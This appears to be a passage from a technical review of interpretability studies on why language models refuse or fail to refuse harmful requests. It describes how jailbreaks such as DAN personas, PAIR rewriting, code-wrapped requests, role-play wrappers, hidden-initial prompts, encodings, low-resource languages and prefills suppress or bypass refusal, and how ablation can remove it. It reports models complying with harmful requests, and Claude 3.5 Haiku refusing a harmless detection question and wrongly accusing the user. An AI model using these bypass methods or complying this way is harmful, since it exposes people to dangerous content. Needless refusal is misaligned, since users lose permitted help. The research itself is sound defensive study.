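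The results for the refusal direction are less clear. Adding it on harmless requests mostly left the answer at "No", which Zhao and colleagues take to mean that the model's judgement of the request had not changed. But a push towards refusal would also produce "No", so this case can't distinguish the two explanations. The harmful request is more informative, because there adding the direction turned "Certainly" into "No". As a verdict, that would mean the model now judged the request harmless, which would be a very odd effect for a refusal signal to have. More likely, the direction promotes words of refusal whatever the question, and in this task the nearest such word is "No".

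A reader of the forum post, jamies, objected to calling this refusal, because a model that answers "No" has answered the question. jamies argued that if the vector made models refuse, the steered model should have declined to say whether the prompt could cause harm, so the experiment might be a case where the refusal direction fails to produce a refusal. Zhao replied that the name describes what the vector does, and that its effect may be shallower than true refusal, since it seems to elicit refusing words directly. Zhao left open whether models have a general concept of declining or whether, for them, refusing is only producing such words. Zhao also said that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the model could sometimes decline and sometimes still answer something like "No".

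The objection is a good reason to question the name "refusal direction", but the two directions are still separate, because the harmfulness direction does something that the refusal direction doesn't. The objection does imply that a refusal reading is best understood as measuring a push towards refusing words, which is a late and fairly superficial step in the process that leads to a refusal.

### Harm recognition without refusal training

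If the two signals are separate, a model should be able to recognise harm even if it hasn't been trained to refuse. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested 12 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. Some were only pretrained, some were also instruction-tuned, and some were "abliterated", meaning that the refusal direction had been removed from their weights. In all of them, a direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples separated the two kinds of request. Most of the models were small, with between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters, though the study went up to 9 billion within one family. As with any probe, this result shows that the information is present but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

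Some evidence suggests that later training makes harm recognition matter more to behaviour. The exploratory forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* extracted harmfulness directions from snapshots of the Olmo model at different points in its training and used them to steer the finished chat model. Directions from late in pretraining had modest effects of the expected kind, while those from any snapshot after pretraining were much more effective.

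Treating harmfulness as a single direction is a simplification, however. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of risk than refusal directions do. An unusual kind of harm may therefore show up only weakly along a direction averaged over many harmful requests. A low harm reading can mean either that the model did not recognise the harm or that the researchers measured along the wrong direction.

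### What jailbreaks do to the two readings

Zhao and colleagues applied the same scores to three kinds of jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, persuasion, and prompt templates. The refusal score was negative overall, so the states at the end of the chat template resembled those of accepted requests. The harm score remained high for only some of the jailbreaks, and those cases are consistent with suppression of refusal.

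The July 2025 abstract describes certain jailbreaks as reducing refusal without "reversing" the model's belief that the request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues use "belief" to mean which cluster a state falls in. In the conference version, they replaced "reversing" with "suppressing". The later wording makes a stronger claim, because a harm score can fall a long way without changing sign. A score that stays on the harmful side shows that the model doesn't represent the request as harmless, but the score may still be lower than it is for the plain request.

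*HARC* looked at individual attacks in more detail. It used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to build a harm direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction just after it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and separate in the later layers. The main readings come from layer 27, where the directions are close to perpendicular. The choice of layer matters because any prompt that lowers one reading will also lower the other wherever the two directions nearly coincide.

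In Llama, DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack each gave a different pattern. The table sets each attack beside the account that fits it best.

| Attack | Harm reading | Refusal reading | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | High | Low | Suppression |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | Below zero | Active | Override, though a high harm reading would be more usual |
| CodeAttack (request inside code) | Near zero | Low | Non-engagement |

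These patterns also appear at layers other than 27. Harmful prompts and DAN prompts gave positive harm readings from layer 12 to layer 28, CodeAttack readings stayed near zero throughout the network, and PAIR readings were negative at nearly every layer.

PAIR is the hardest attack to classify. *HARC* suggests that the rewriting makes the request resemble educational or safety-minded text, which the model represents as even less harmful than an ordinary benign prompt. It is unclear why such a prompt would have an active refusal signal, though the refusal direction may be responding to some other feature of the rewritten text. *HARC* also took measurements for PAIR without intervening on the signal, so it lacks the causal evidence that the override account needs. The label "override" therefore only describes two measurements, and the mechanism is still unknown.

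The results differ in Qwen2.5-7B, although CodeAttack again overlapped with benign prompts. DAN gave moderate to high readings on both the harm and refusal directions, which would make it override in Qwen but suppression in Llama. *HARC* reports a moderate to high harm reading for PAIR in one analysis and a negative one in a survey of all layers, and the two are hard to reconcile. Refusal readings were also weaker in Qwen for every kind of attack. An attack may therefore work by different mechanisms in different models.

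*HARC* then took readings while the model was answering. The model would normally refuse to write harmful text, so *HARC* ablated the refusal direction to obtain examples. It computed a harm direction for the response by subtracting the average state for benign answers from the average for harmful answers, and a refusal direction by subtracting the average for harmful answers from the average for refusals. Under DAN and PAIR, both readings were strong once the answer was under way. Under CodeAttack they were weaker, but the harm reading in Llama was clearly above that for benign answers. This suggests that the model registered some of the harm during the answer after missing it in the prompt, which is why CodeAttack fits non-engagement as a failure to register the harm in time.

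The strength of these later readings is uncertain because *HARC* plotted each type of prompt at the token where its reading peaked. Picking the peak makes a signal easier to find and shows little about how long it lasts. Still, the pattern was suggestive enough for the paper to propose a training method that ties harm and refusal together in both the prompt and the answer.

### Role-play and matched requests

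Persona prompts such as DAN are the clearest case of suppression in Llama, and Chowdhury and colleagues studied similar role-play much more closely. They wrote four wrappers that surround a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer. They tested these on requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, in four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B). The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of harmful requests without a wrapper, depending on the model and test set, and 0% to 10.4% with one, averaged over the four wrappers. Qwen3 refused none of the wrapped requests.

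Gemma's 41.0% refusal rate on HarmBench is probably too low. A program counted refusals by matching stock phrases, and it seems to have missed many of them. The rate was 67.4% when another language model judged, by meaning, a separate set of Gemma's answers to 200 of the HarmBench requests. The gap was larger on AdvBench, where phrase-matching gave 52.7% and judging by meaning gave 98.8%. The real fall under role-play is therefore, if anything, larger than the measured one.

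For every harmful request, the researchers wrote a benign one with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. A prompt about fictional spies, for example, changes a model's internal state in many ways unrelated to harm. Comparing the two requests inside the same wrapper cancels out most of those changes, because both prompts cause them.

Their projection score, (d · r) / (r · r), measures how much of r, the average difference between plain harmful and benign requests, survives in d, the same difference inside the wrapper. Suppose the states have only two numbers, with r = (2, 0) and d = (0.2, 0.3). Then

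d · r = 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4

r · r = 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4

score = 0.4 / 4 = 0.1

Inside the wrapper, the harmful and benign requests differ along the original direction, r, by only a tenth as much as they do outside it. The 0.3 component adds nothing to this difference because it is at right angles to r.

A score can be low because the difference has shrunk, because it points in a different direction, or both. In the example, d has a length of about 0.36, which is 18% of the length of r, and its cosine similarity to r is about 0.55. Multiplying 0.18 by 0.55 gives the score of 0.1. These values are close to the real averages for Qwen2.5 on AdvBench at the assistant-start tokens, where the length ratio was 0.17 and the cosine similarity was 0.53.

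Chowdhury and colleagues computed the score over all the request's tokens and again over the assistant-start tokens. They did this separately for requests where role-play removed the refusal and for those where the model still refused. Each model's score is averaged over the last quarter of its layers, and the table gives the range across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 is absent because it had no refusals under role-play to compare.

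| Test set | Outcome under role-play | Score at the request | Score at assistant start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusal removed | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench | Refusal held | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | Refusal removed | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench | Refusal held | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

This pattern fits suppression. The difference between harmful and benign prompts largely survives at the request and mostly disappears by the time the model starts its answer. The score at the request is about the same whether or not the model refuses, so it barely predicts refusal, while the score at assistant start does differ. Even where the model still refused, the score at assistant start had dropped by 60% or more, so these models can apparently lose much of the contrast and still refuse.

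Some of the groups in which refusal held were very small. With one wrapper, Llama still refused only four AdvBench requests. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a single reference r for both groups, and left out wrappers with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 retained refusals. The gap at assistant start remained in every version. They also found that the gap came more from a reduction in the difference's length than from a change in its direction. In all 20 combinations of model, test set and wrapper, the difference was proportionally shorter in the group that lost its refusals, but its cosine similarity to r was lower in only 13.

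Letting Qwen3-14B reason in writing before it answered made little difference. It gave harmful answers to 91.6% of the role-play prompts on AdvBench with reasoning switched on, compared with 97.4% without. Its score at assistant start, measured before the reasoning began, was about 0.07 in both cases. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite earlier work with a similar behavioural finding, in which models complied under role-play despite noting the danger in their written reasoning.

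### What the score leaves out

The high score at the request is partly expected, because part of each wrapper comes after the request and, like an adversarial suffix, can't change the model's states over the request. Only the persona and the part of the scenario that come first could have lowered the score there. The contrast between the two positions is therefore partly a result of the architecture. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the pattern as proof that a particular transfer mechanism has failed.

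For Llama and the Qwen models, the plain prompts also differed from the role-play ones in having a short standard system message (a general instruction that comes before the user's turn). Gemma accepts no system messages, so its prompts did not differ in this way, and it gave the same result on AdvBench, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at assistant start. The missing message is therefore unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though it could have affected the size of the drop in the other models.

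The score measures the gap between harmful and benign requests, so it would also fall if a wrapper made benign requests look more suspicious, even if the signal for harmful requests stayed the same. The wrappers did affect benign requests. When Llama received benign requests with one wrapper's scenario and answer instructions, a model judge found harmful material in 31% of Llama's answers. To show that role-play weakens the signal for harmful requests in particular, the researchers had to change that signal and see whether refusal returned.

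### Putting the signal back

Their repair adds back what the role-play removed. At the assistant-start tokens of a harmful role-play prompt, in one layer at a time, they added

α (r − d)

to the model's state, where α sets the strength. With the numbers above, r − d is (1.8, −0.3). At a strength of 1, this restores exactly the average difference that existed between plain harmful and benign requests, while the role-play text remains in the prompt.

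In Llama, the best settings restored refusal on every harmful request that role-play had switched from refusal to compliance, for all four wrappers and both test sets. They restored refusal on 76% to 100% of such requests in Gemma and 71% to 100% in Qwen2.5. Results for Qwen3 varied widely by wrapper. On AdvBench, its refusal rate rose by 99 and 100 percentage points with two wrappers, but by only 0.2 points with another.

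This is close to a proper test of suppression, but the strongest results used strengths of 1.5 to 3, which put back more than the role-play had removed. A large enough push towards refusal will make a model refuse almost anything. Chowdhury and colleagues applied the repair only to harmful prompts. They tried many layers and strengths, and calculated r and d from the same requests they used to test the repair. They call these results exploratory. The repair establishes that the states at assistant start can control refusal under role-play, but not that the measured loss is the whole reason the models complied.

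The opposite experiment took plain harmful requests and removed the component of each assistant-start state that lies along r. At the best settings, this stopped up to 96.8% of the refusals. Those settings used strengths of 2 to 3, which reverse the component, whereas a strength of 1 only removes it. In Qwen3, the intervention lowered refusal on AdvBench by at most 6.4 points, which suggests that its refusals depend on more than this one direction.

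### Which parts of the prompt matter

The wrappers' effect depended on combining their components. Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 gave harmful answers to 13.9% of plain requests. Adding only the persona, the scenario or the answer instructions raised this rate by between 3.7 and 12.5 points, while adding all three raised it to 80.2%. Assigning a fixed effect to each component would leave most of this increase unexplained.

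Studies also have to count refusals and harmful answers separately. Two of the combinations had almost the same refusal rate, 23.6% and 23.7%, but produced harmful answers in 50.5% and 65.8% of cases. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor useful to an attacker. A study that counts every answer other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak will therefore overstate how much harm the attack can do.

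To see how a component acts inside the model, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the assistant-start states with and without the component, then moved the states towards the average without it. This time they chose the settings on one set of requests and tested them on another. When the prompt had no persona, undoing the scenario this way reduced harmful answers in all four models, by 13 to 72 points.

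The edit also raised refusal of benign requests in the same wrapper, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. In Gemma, this exceeded the 74.6-point rise for harmful requests. So the edit increases refusal in general rather than selectively restoring the model's response to harm.

In one of the role-play wrappers, 82% of Gemma's unedited answers to benign requests were already repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9% were useful. After the edit in one layer, every answer was a refusal, but 43% were judged useful, because a refusal can include safe advice. The role-play had damaged Gemma's answers so badly that refusing was sometimes an improvement. An edit that makes the model refuse every benign request in a role-play would still be a poor safeguard.

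### Three heads, but no pathway

Adding a vector to the whole state can't show which parts of the network produced the change. To identify them, the researchers replaced the outputs of individual components in Llama-3.1-8B at the assistant-start tokens. Replacing the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with their outputs from the same prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Doing the same with random groups of three other heads did not reproduce the effect.

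The answer instructions worked through different components. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 10 reduced harmful compliance by 33.3 points, and replacing three heads in layer 12 reduced it by 29.5. On a smaller set of 32 requests, replacing the MLP output alone reduced it by 40.6 points, replacing the heads alone by 34.4, and replacing both by 53.1. Role-play therefore acts in more than one place, even within one model and one wrapper.

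It is unclear what the three heads in layer 15 respond to. Chowdhury and colleagues guessed that the heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. The researchers took the heads' outputs from prompts that asked the model to carry out an activity and inserted them into prompts that asked it to analyse the activity. This reduced harmful compliance by 44 to 59 points.

But swapping the heads' outputs between two differently worded requests for analysis also changed compliance. The heads are therefore sensitive to wording, and the experiment doesn't isolate a stable distinction between acting and analysing.

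Chowdhury and colleagues also failed to trace a route through the network. Holding the heads in layer 12 at their original outputs made no difference to the effect of the MLP in layer 10, though it should have weakened that effect if the MLP worked by changing what those heads do. Tests of later components gave results no different from those for randomly chosen ones. The researchers conclude that the components they found jointly influence the answer, but they do not claim to have identified a pathway. They also did not establish that the three heads in layer 15 reduce refusal by lowering the score at assistant start, so the score measurement and the head replacement remain separate pieces of evidence.

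The estimate of the head effect's size is also less independent than one from new requests would be, because 230 of the 258 requests used for the final figure had appeared in earlier analyses that could have guided the choice of where to look. The detailed work covers one model and one wrapper.

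## When the model does not recognise the harm in time

A role-play prompt usually leaves the harmful request in plain view. Other jailbreaks disguise the request, so the model has to work out what the user wants before it can refuse. If it does so too late, nothing triggers the refusal signal in time. Chowdhury and colleagues could not trace a route through Llama by replacing components, but Anthropic's interpretability team has built a tool for tracing such routes and used it on a jailbreak that hides a dangerous word in the initials of other words.

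### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps how a model's features affected each other and the output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain how to make one in *Circuit Tracing*. The neurons in a model's MLPs are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model". The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features.

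The best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce but have no interpretation. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed. With a similar fix for layer normalisation, the corrected model gives exactly the original outputs on that prompt, although it may reach them by different steps.

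Once attention is fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = a × w

Here, a measures how active feature s is, and w is the total strength of the direct connections from s to t. Feature t adds up all its incoming effects and becomes active if the sum passes a threshold. Suppose a feature for making a bomb has a threshold of 3.5. If it receives 3 from features for bombs and 1 from features for making things, the sum is 4 and it becomes active, though neither input would be enough by itself.

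Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. Pruning removes the nodes that contribute little to the chosen output word. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which together explain about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain. The researchers label them by looking at text that activates them, and group similar ones by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by changing the features' activity in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced these with features for California,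 Haiku answered Sacramento.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. The method also has two limits that matter for refusal. Because it holds attention fixed, a graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. A graph also normally includes only active features, so it can't explain why a refusal feature stayed inactive. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have replicated and extended the method, in work presented on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

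### The circuit for a plain refusal

When a user asks plainly how to make a bomb, Haiku refuses, and its refusals very often begin with "I". Lindsey and colleagues therefore traced the causes of that first word. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These features and the word "make" together activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. The features for dangerous requests combine with features for a dialogue between a human and an assistant to activate a cluster for harmful requests and refusals, which makes the model more likely to begin with "I".

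The refusal thus depends more on a combination of ideas than on a forbidden word. In another of their examples, Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at connections that hold across prompts. They found that features for particular dangers, which are active mostly in ordinary text, feed more general features for harmful requests, which are active mostly in dialogues with an assistant. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model about many separate kinds of harm, and that later training connects these to a general "harmful request" feature. As evidence, they note that transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. But such transcoders would be unlikely to learn refusal features even if the model had them,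 because pretraining text contains few dialogues with an assistant.

The harmful-request features often activated on the line breaks between the user's request and the start of the assistant's turn. This fits the evidence from other models that information about harm turns into a refusal signal at the assistant-start tokens.

### A word hidden in initials

The jailbreak gives Haiku a nonsense phrase and asks it to join the words' first letters and explain how to make what they spell. It only partly works. Haiku writes the hidden word, "BOMB", adds a sentence of general information about making one, and then declines to give details.

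The graph suggests that Haiku begins writing "BOMB" without having decoded the message, rather than decoding it and deciding to answer anyway. Haiku extracts the initial of each word separately, and each initial raises the probability of outputs with that letter in that position. Together these effects favour "BOMB", but Lindsey and colleagues found no point at which the letters combine into the concept of a bomb. The absence of a feature from the graph is weak evidence, since error nodes could hide it. But Haiku also had roughly a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong, which suggests that it was assembling letters.

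At the assistant-start tokens, before the answer begins, two features related to harmful requests or refusals reached only about 2% of their level on the plain request, and a less specific one reached 30%. These low levels make this stage a good example of non-engagement.

More surprisingly, Haiku did not refuse even after it had written the word. The graphs for its next few words show mostly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards refusal. On the word "BOMB", the two most relevant harm or refusal features reached about 30% and 10% of their level on the plain request. Features for bombs and for a request for instructions were active, but the features for making a bomb were not. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku's attention heads had failed to connect bombs with the request for instructions.

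To test this, the researchers activated one of the "make a bomb" features on the word "BOMB", at ten times the strength it reached naturally a few words later. This activated the harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse at once. For comparison, they activated features that respond to "bomb" in more general contexts. These raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to 6%, but did not make it the most likely response at any strength.

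Supplying the missing harm signal early brings back the refusal, as non-engagement predicts. The contrast with the general bomb features is the most convincing part, because it shows that the effect needs more than a stronger signal about bombs. However, the experiment used the harm signal at ten times its natural strength, so it shows only that Haiku's refusal mechanism could still respond, not that an ordinary level of recognition would have been enough.

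### Harm recognised in the middle of a sentence

Once Haiku had written "To make a bomb", its own answer supplied the missing connection, and the features for making a bomb rose to about 80% of their level on the plain request. After that, the model could recognise what it was doing, but it usually kept answering.

At that point, Haiku had about a 5% chance of starting a refusal with "I". One word later, it still refused in about 30% of continuations, ending the sentence with a statement that it would not give specifics. After it named a first ingredient, it nearly always continued to the end of the sentence or clause. Features for a new sentence then combined with the harmful-request features to make the word "However" more likely, and Haiku declined to go further.

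This later stage is override, because the refusal signal was present and made refusal a real possibility, but the tendency to complete a grammatical sentence outweighed it. Consistent with this, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective when the answer contained no punctuation. Changing one word of the nonsense phrase was enough to make Haiku very likely to refuse as soon as it had written "To make a bomb".

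It is less clear how starting a new sentence lets the model refuse. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features but kept attention fixed, Haiku mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When they let attention change, Haiku continued to comply. New-sentence features therefore seem to work mainly by changing where the attention heads attend, which an attribution graph leaves out.

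Other models show signs of a similar delay. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) observed that several models sometimes add a safety disclaimer after writing harmful text. It argues that the models recognise the harm while writing but continue because of a drive for coherence. A disclaimer alone is weak evidence, since a model could add one routinely. *HARC* similarly argues that the strong refusal readings during answers to DAN and PAIR prompts come too late to change the answer. Prefill experiments, in which researchers write the opening of the answer, test the effect of those first words more directly.

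In Haiku's answer, then, refusal did not engage at first and was overridden later. This result comes from one prompt on one model. A later study compared graphs for 30 attacks to look for a mechanism they might share.

### A failed jailbreak with a different cause

Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey examined a variant of this jailbreak in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results. The prompt spelled "bomb" with spaces between the letters, and Haiku refused. They had expected a case between the plain request and the successful jailbreak, in which Haiku would come closer to complying but still refuse for the usual reason.

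As in the earlier study, the graph showed Haiku putting the letters together, which activated features for bombs and then features for harmful requests. But the features for making a bomb, which had been essential in that study, did not appear to play a part, and the word "make" contributed very little.

If "make" hardly matters, replacing it with "detect" should not change the response. As predicted, Haiku refused the harmless version, and its reply wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create explosives. It also refused a question about detecting a bomb when the word was spelled out with spaces, although it answered the same question in normal spelling. It also answered the harmless question when the word was hidden in initials instead. Spacing out the letters made Haiku more likely to refuse, regardless of what the user wanted to do.

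Haiku made the false accusation because it had begun to refuse and had to finish the sentence with something it would refuse to do. Making a bomb was an obvious candidate. Chen and Lindsey tested this explanation by strongly suppressing the features for an assistant refusing. The features for saying "making" then became inactive, and the sentence continued with bomb detection, the topic the user had actually raised. Grammar can therefore commit a model to a refusal as well as to a harmful answer.

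The graph did not show why Haiku refused. One bomb feature promoted several harmful-request features, but it was even more active on the normally spelled question about detecting a bomb, which Haiku answered. The other causes traced back mostly to error nodes. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the spaced letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence for this, such as a feature for disguised text.

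Some feature labels also proved unreliable. A few features in the graph seemed specific to making bombs because the text sample used to interpret them was too narrow. On a wider range of prompts, one of these was just as active for a username containing "bomb" or for a bomb emoji. The first study also warrants some caution, since its argument depends on distinguishing features for bombs from features for making them.

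This method may work especially poorly on disguised prompts. Ameisen and colleagues examined another one, a request for malicious software in scrambled text, which Haiku also refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. They suggest that the transcoder does poorly on text so unlike its training data. If so, graphs will tend to work on mild disguises and fail on strong ones, and the successful graphs will give a biased picture of how disguised requests work.

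### Encoded prompts: harm lost or harm unused?

Zhang and colleagues found behaviour similar to Haiku's response to spaced letters. When requests were written in look-alike characters, Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful and harmless ones equally often. The four models they tested could usually restate the disguised text correctly, and about as well for harmless requests as for harmful ones, so trouble reading the harmless requests doesn't explain why the models refused them.

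The disguise consisted of altered characters and a statement that the request was encoded. When Zhang and colleagues kept the statement but left the characters unaltered, Llama still refused 83% of harmless requests, far more than without the statement. Much of Llama's apparent caution was therefore a response to the statement. In Qwen2.5-7B, the statement made almost no difference, but the altered characters raised refusals of harmless requests from 12% to 33%.

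More safety training didn't close the gap between plain and disguised text. Zhang and colleagues followed one model, Tülu 3, through three published stages of its training and measured how much more often it refused harmful requests than harmless ones. This difference grew by 25 percentage points for plain text and 26 for disguised text. At the end, it was still 34 points smaller for disguised text, almost the same gap as at the start.

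These results show that refusals no longer track whether a request is harmful. The models may fail to recognise the harm, or they may recognise it but not use that information. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the models' internal states on plain requests and then applied it to encoded ones. The probe separated harmful from harmless encoded requests almost perfectly in all four models, which seemed to show that the information about harm had survived the encoding.

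They later withdrew the result because they had tested the probe on encoded versions of the same requests they had used to fit it. If a model can decode a request, its internal state will resemble its state for the plain version, so the probe could succeed by recognising individual requests without tracking harm. When the researchers tested it on requests they had not used to fit it, the probability that it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. In every model, a comparable probe did better on plain text.

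Judging by the corrected scores, encoding may degrade the information about harm, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it does. They had only 100 requests of each kind and did not intervene on the models. The answer would help developers decide whether to do more safety training on encoded text or repair the link between harm information and refusal. Earlier findings that harm probes carry over to encoded prompts may have the same flaw where the data used to fit the probe included the test requests in plain form.

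A masked diffusion language model fills in its whole answer over several passes, so it has internal states for the answer's positions before it has chosen any words. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a classifier using only the model's states over the prompt worked well on PAIR attacks, but missed more requests when attacks obscured the intent or restructured the input. For one such attack, a classifier using the states at the empty answer positions caught many of the harmful requests that the first had missed. This resembles the CodeAttack result in *HARC*, where the harm reading rose only during the answer. But both classifiers are external tools, so neither result shows that the model itself uses the information.

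### Other languages

Translation is in some ways a simpler test than encoding, because it changes a request's language without hiding anything. Models still refuse harmful requests far less often in languages that are rare in their training data. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured refusals in three models and 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text online, such as English and Japanese, but 43.9% in languages with little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. They refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the languages with little text online, so they were responding to something about harm, but not reliably.

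Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the ten best-resourced languages and applied it to the others. In most languages, a harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring above a harmless one, including in some where the models refused less than a quarter of harmful requests. But harmful prompts scored lower overall in the low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

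To repair this, the team trained a small classifier on the models' internal states and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. The system added the harmfulness direction when the classifier classified a prompt as harmful, and removed it otherwise. In the low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose to 67.2% on average, while refusals of harmless ones rose only to 12.7%. The table shows each model's refusal rates before the repair. Its last column shows how often the system had added the direction without effect, as a share of the harmful requests that the model still didn't refuse after the repair. The classifier had labelled the rest of these requests harmless.

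| Model | Refusals, high-resource languages | Refusals, low-resource languages | Remaining failures despite adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 6.3% |

In Gemma, then, better detection would fix most of what remains, whereas in Qwen most failures have some other cause.

The paper's title claims more than this evidence can support. Aziz and colleagues built their direction at the final token of the prompt, using the same method that Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. Harm and refusal are hard to separate at that position, so the lower scores could reflect a weaker refusal signal, a weaker harm signal or both. Adding the direction may also strengthen the refusal signal as well as the harm signal.

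In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) avoid part of this problem by measuring harm and refusal separately. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the main Indian languages. In the middle of the network, its harmfulness directions in English and five Indian languages were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of about 0.9. But the average difference between harmful and benign prompts was much larger in English, with a length of 37, than in the other languages, where it was 22 to 25. The harmfulness direction was nearly at right angles to the direction that distinguished refusals from compliant answers.

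Adding the harmfulness direction on a single pass made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect disappeared before the output. Adding it at every step of generation restored refusal in 65% of cases where the model had complied with a harmful request in an Indian language, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same size. It made the model refuse only 4% of benign requests. Because this direction has little in common with the refusal direction, the result is better evidence that a stronger harm signal would help.

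Kompella and Mahajan also found that the attention part of the last layer worked against refusal. Halving its output restored refusal in 54% of cases, and the model then refused one of 35 benign requests. So even in one model, a harm signal that is too weak and a component that opposes refusal may both contribute to the failure to refuse. The researchers studied the mechanism in depth only in Sarvam-30B, which, unlike their comparison model, reasons in writing before it answers.

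Some evidence suggests that models fail to recognise harm in the languages with the least training data. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested three models in 18 languages, fitting a separate harm probe for each language. The probes worked well in all but the lowest-resource group, where those for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to chance in the late layers. In the group just above, which includes Hindi and Swahili, the models often complied even though harm was easy to detect in their internal states. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact but receives too little input.

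One of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. If a weak harm signal were the main reason for weak refusal, languages with stronger harm signals should also have stronger refusal signals. The two were positively correlated in Qwen (0.53), but strongly negatively correlated in Llama (−0.68) and in the third model, Aya (−0.79). The paper also says that harm recognition collapses when a prompt is written phonetically in another script, but its plots of the models' internal states all use ordinary translations.

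The two multilingual studies got different results for Yoruba, though both tested the same versions of Llama and Qwen. Aziz and colleagues could still separate harmful from harmless prompts well above chance in the middle layers, while Ifebi and colleagues could barely do so in late layers. The choice of layers may explain some of the difference, but the prompts also differed. Ifebi and colleagues made each harmless prompt by changing only the harmful phrases in a harmful one, so a probe could not rely on differences in topic or sentence structure. If a model has only a rough grasp of Yoruba, a probe might pass the easier test and fail this one. If that explains the results, adjusting a threshold would catch requests on obviously dangerous topics, but distinguishing a harmful request from a harmless one on the same topic would require a model with a better grasp of Yoruba.

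## How the first words of the answer settle the outcome

A model can recognise harm before it starts answering and still not refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translated a medical model's internal states into words, token by token. A concern about safety appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 requests that it refused, and none of 20 harmless ones. It also appeared for six harmful requests that the model answered. An explicit refusal mostly appeared only as the answer began, and it never appeared for those six. The numbers are small, but they suggest that recognition leads to refusal, or fails to, as the answer begins.

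A prefill tests that opening directly. Someone who controls the software writes the first words of the answer, usually a phrase of agreement, and the model continues from there. Like a suffix, a prefill can't change the states that come before it, so any harm signal or refusal signal that formed over the request or the assistant-start tokens is still present. If the model complies, it has failed at the last two links of the chain, opening with a refusal and keeping to it.

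### A few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this weakness shallow alignment. They compared two early chat models, from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, with their base models, which had only been pretrained. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers began the base models' answers with an apology, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma.

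In ordinary text, a person who starts by declining usually keeps declining, so a base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun. A model can therefore pass most safety tests even if safety training teaches it only how to start one.

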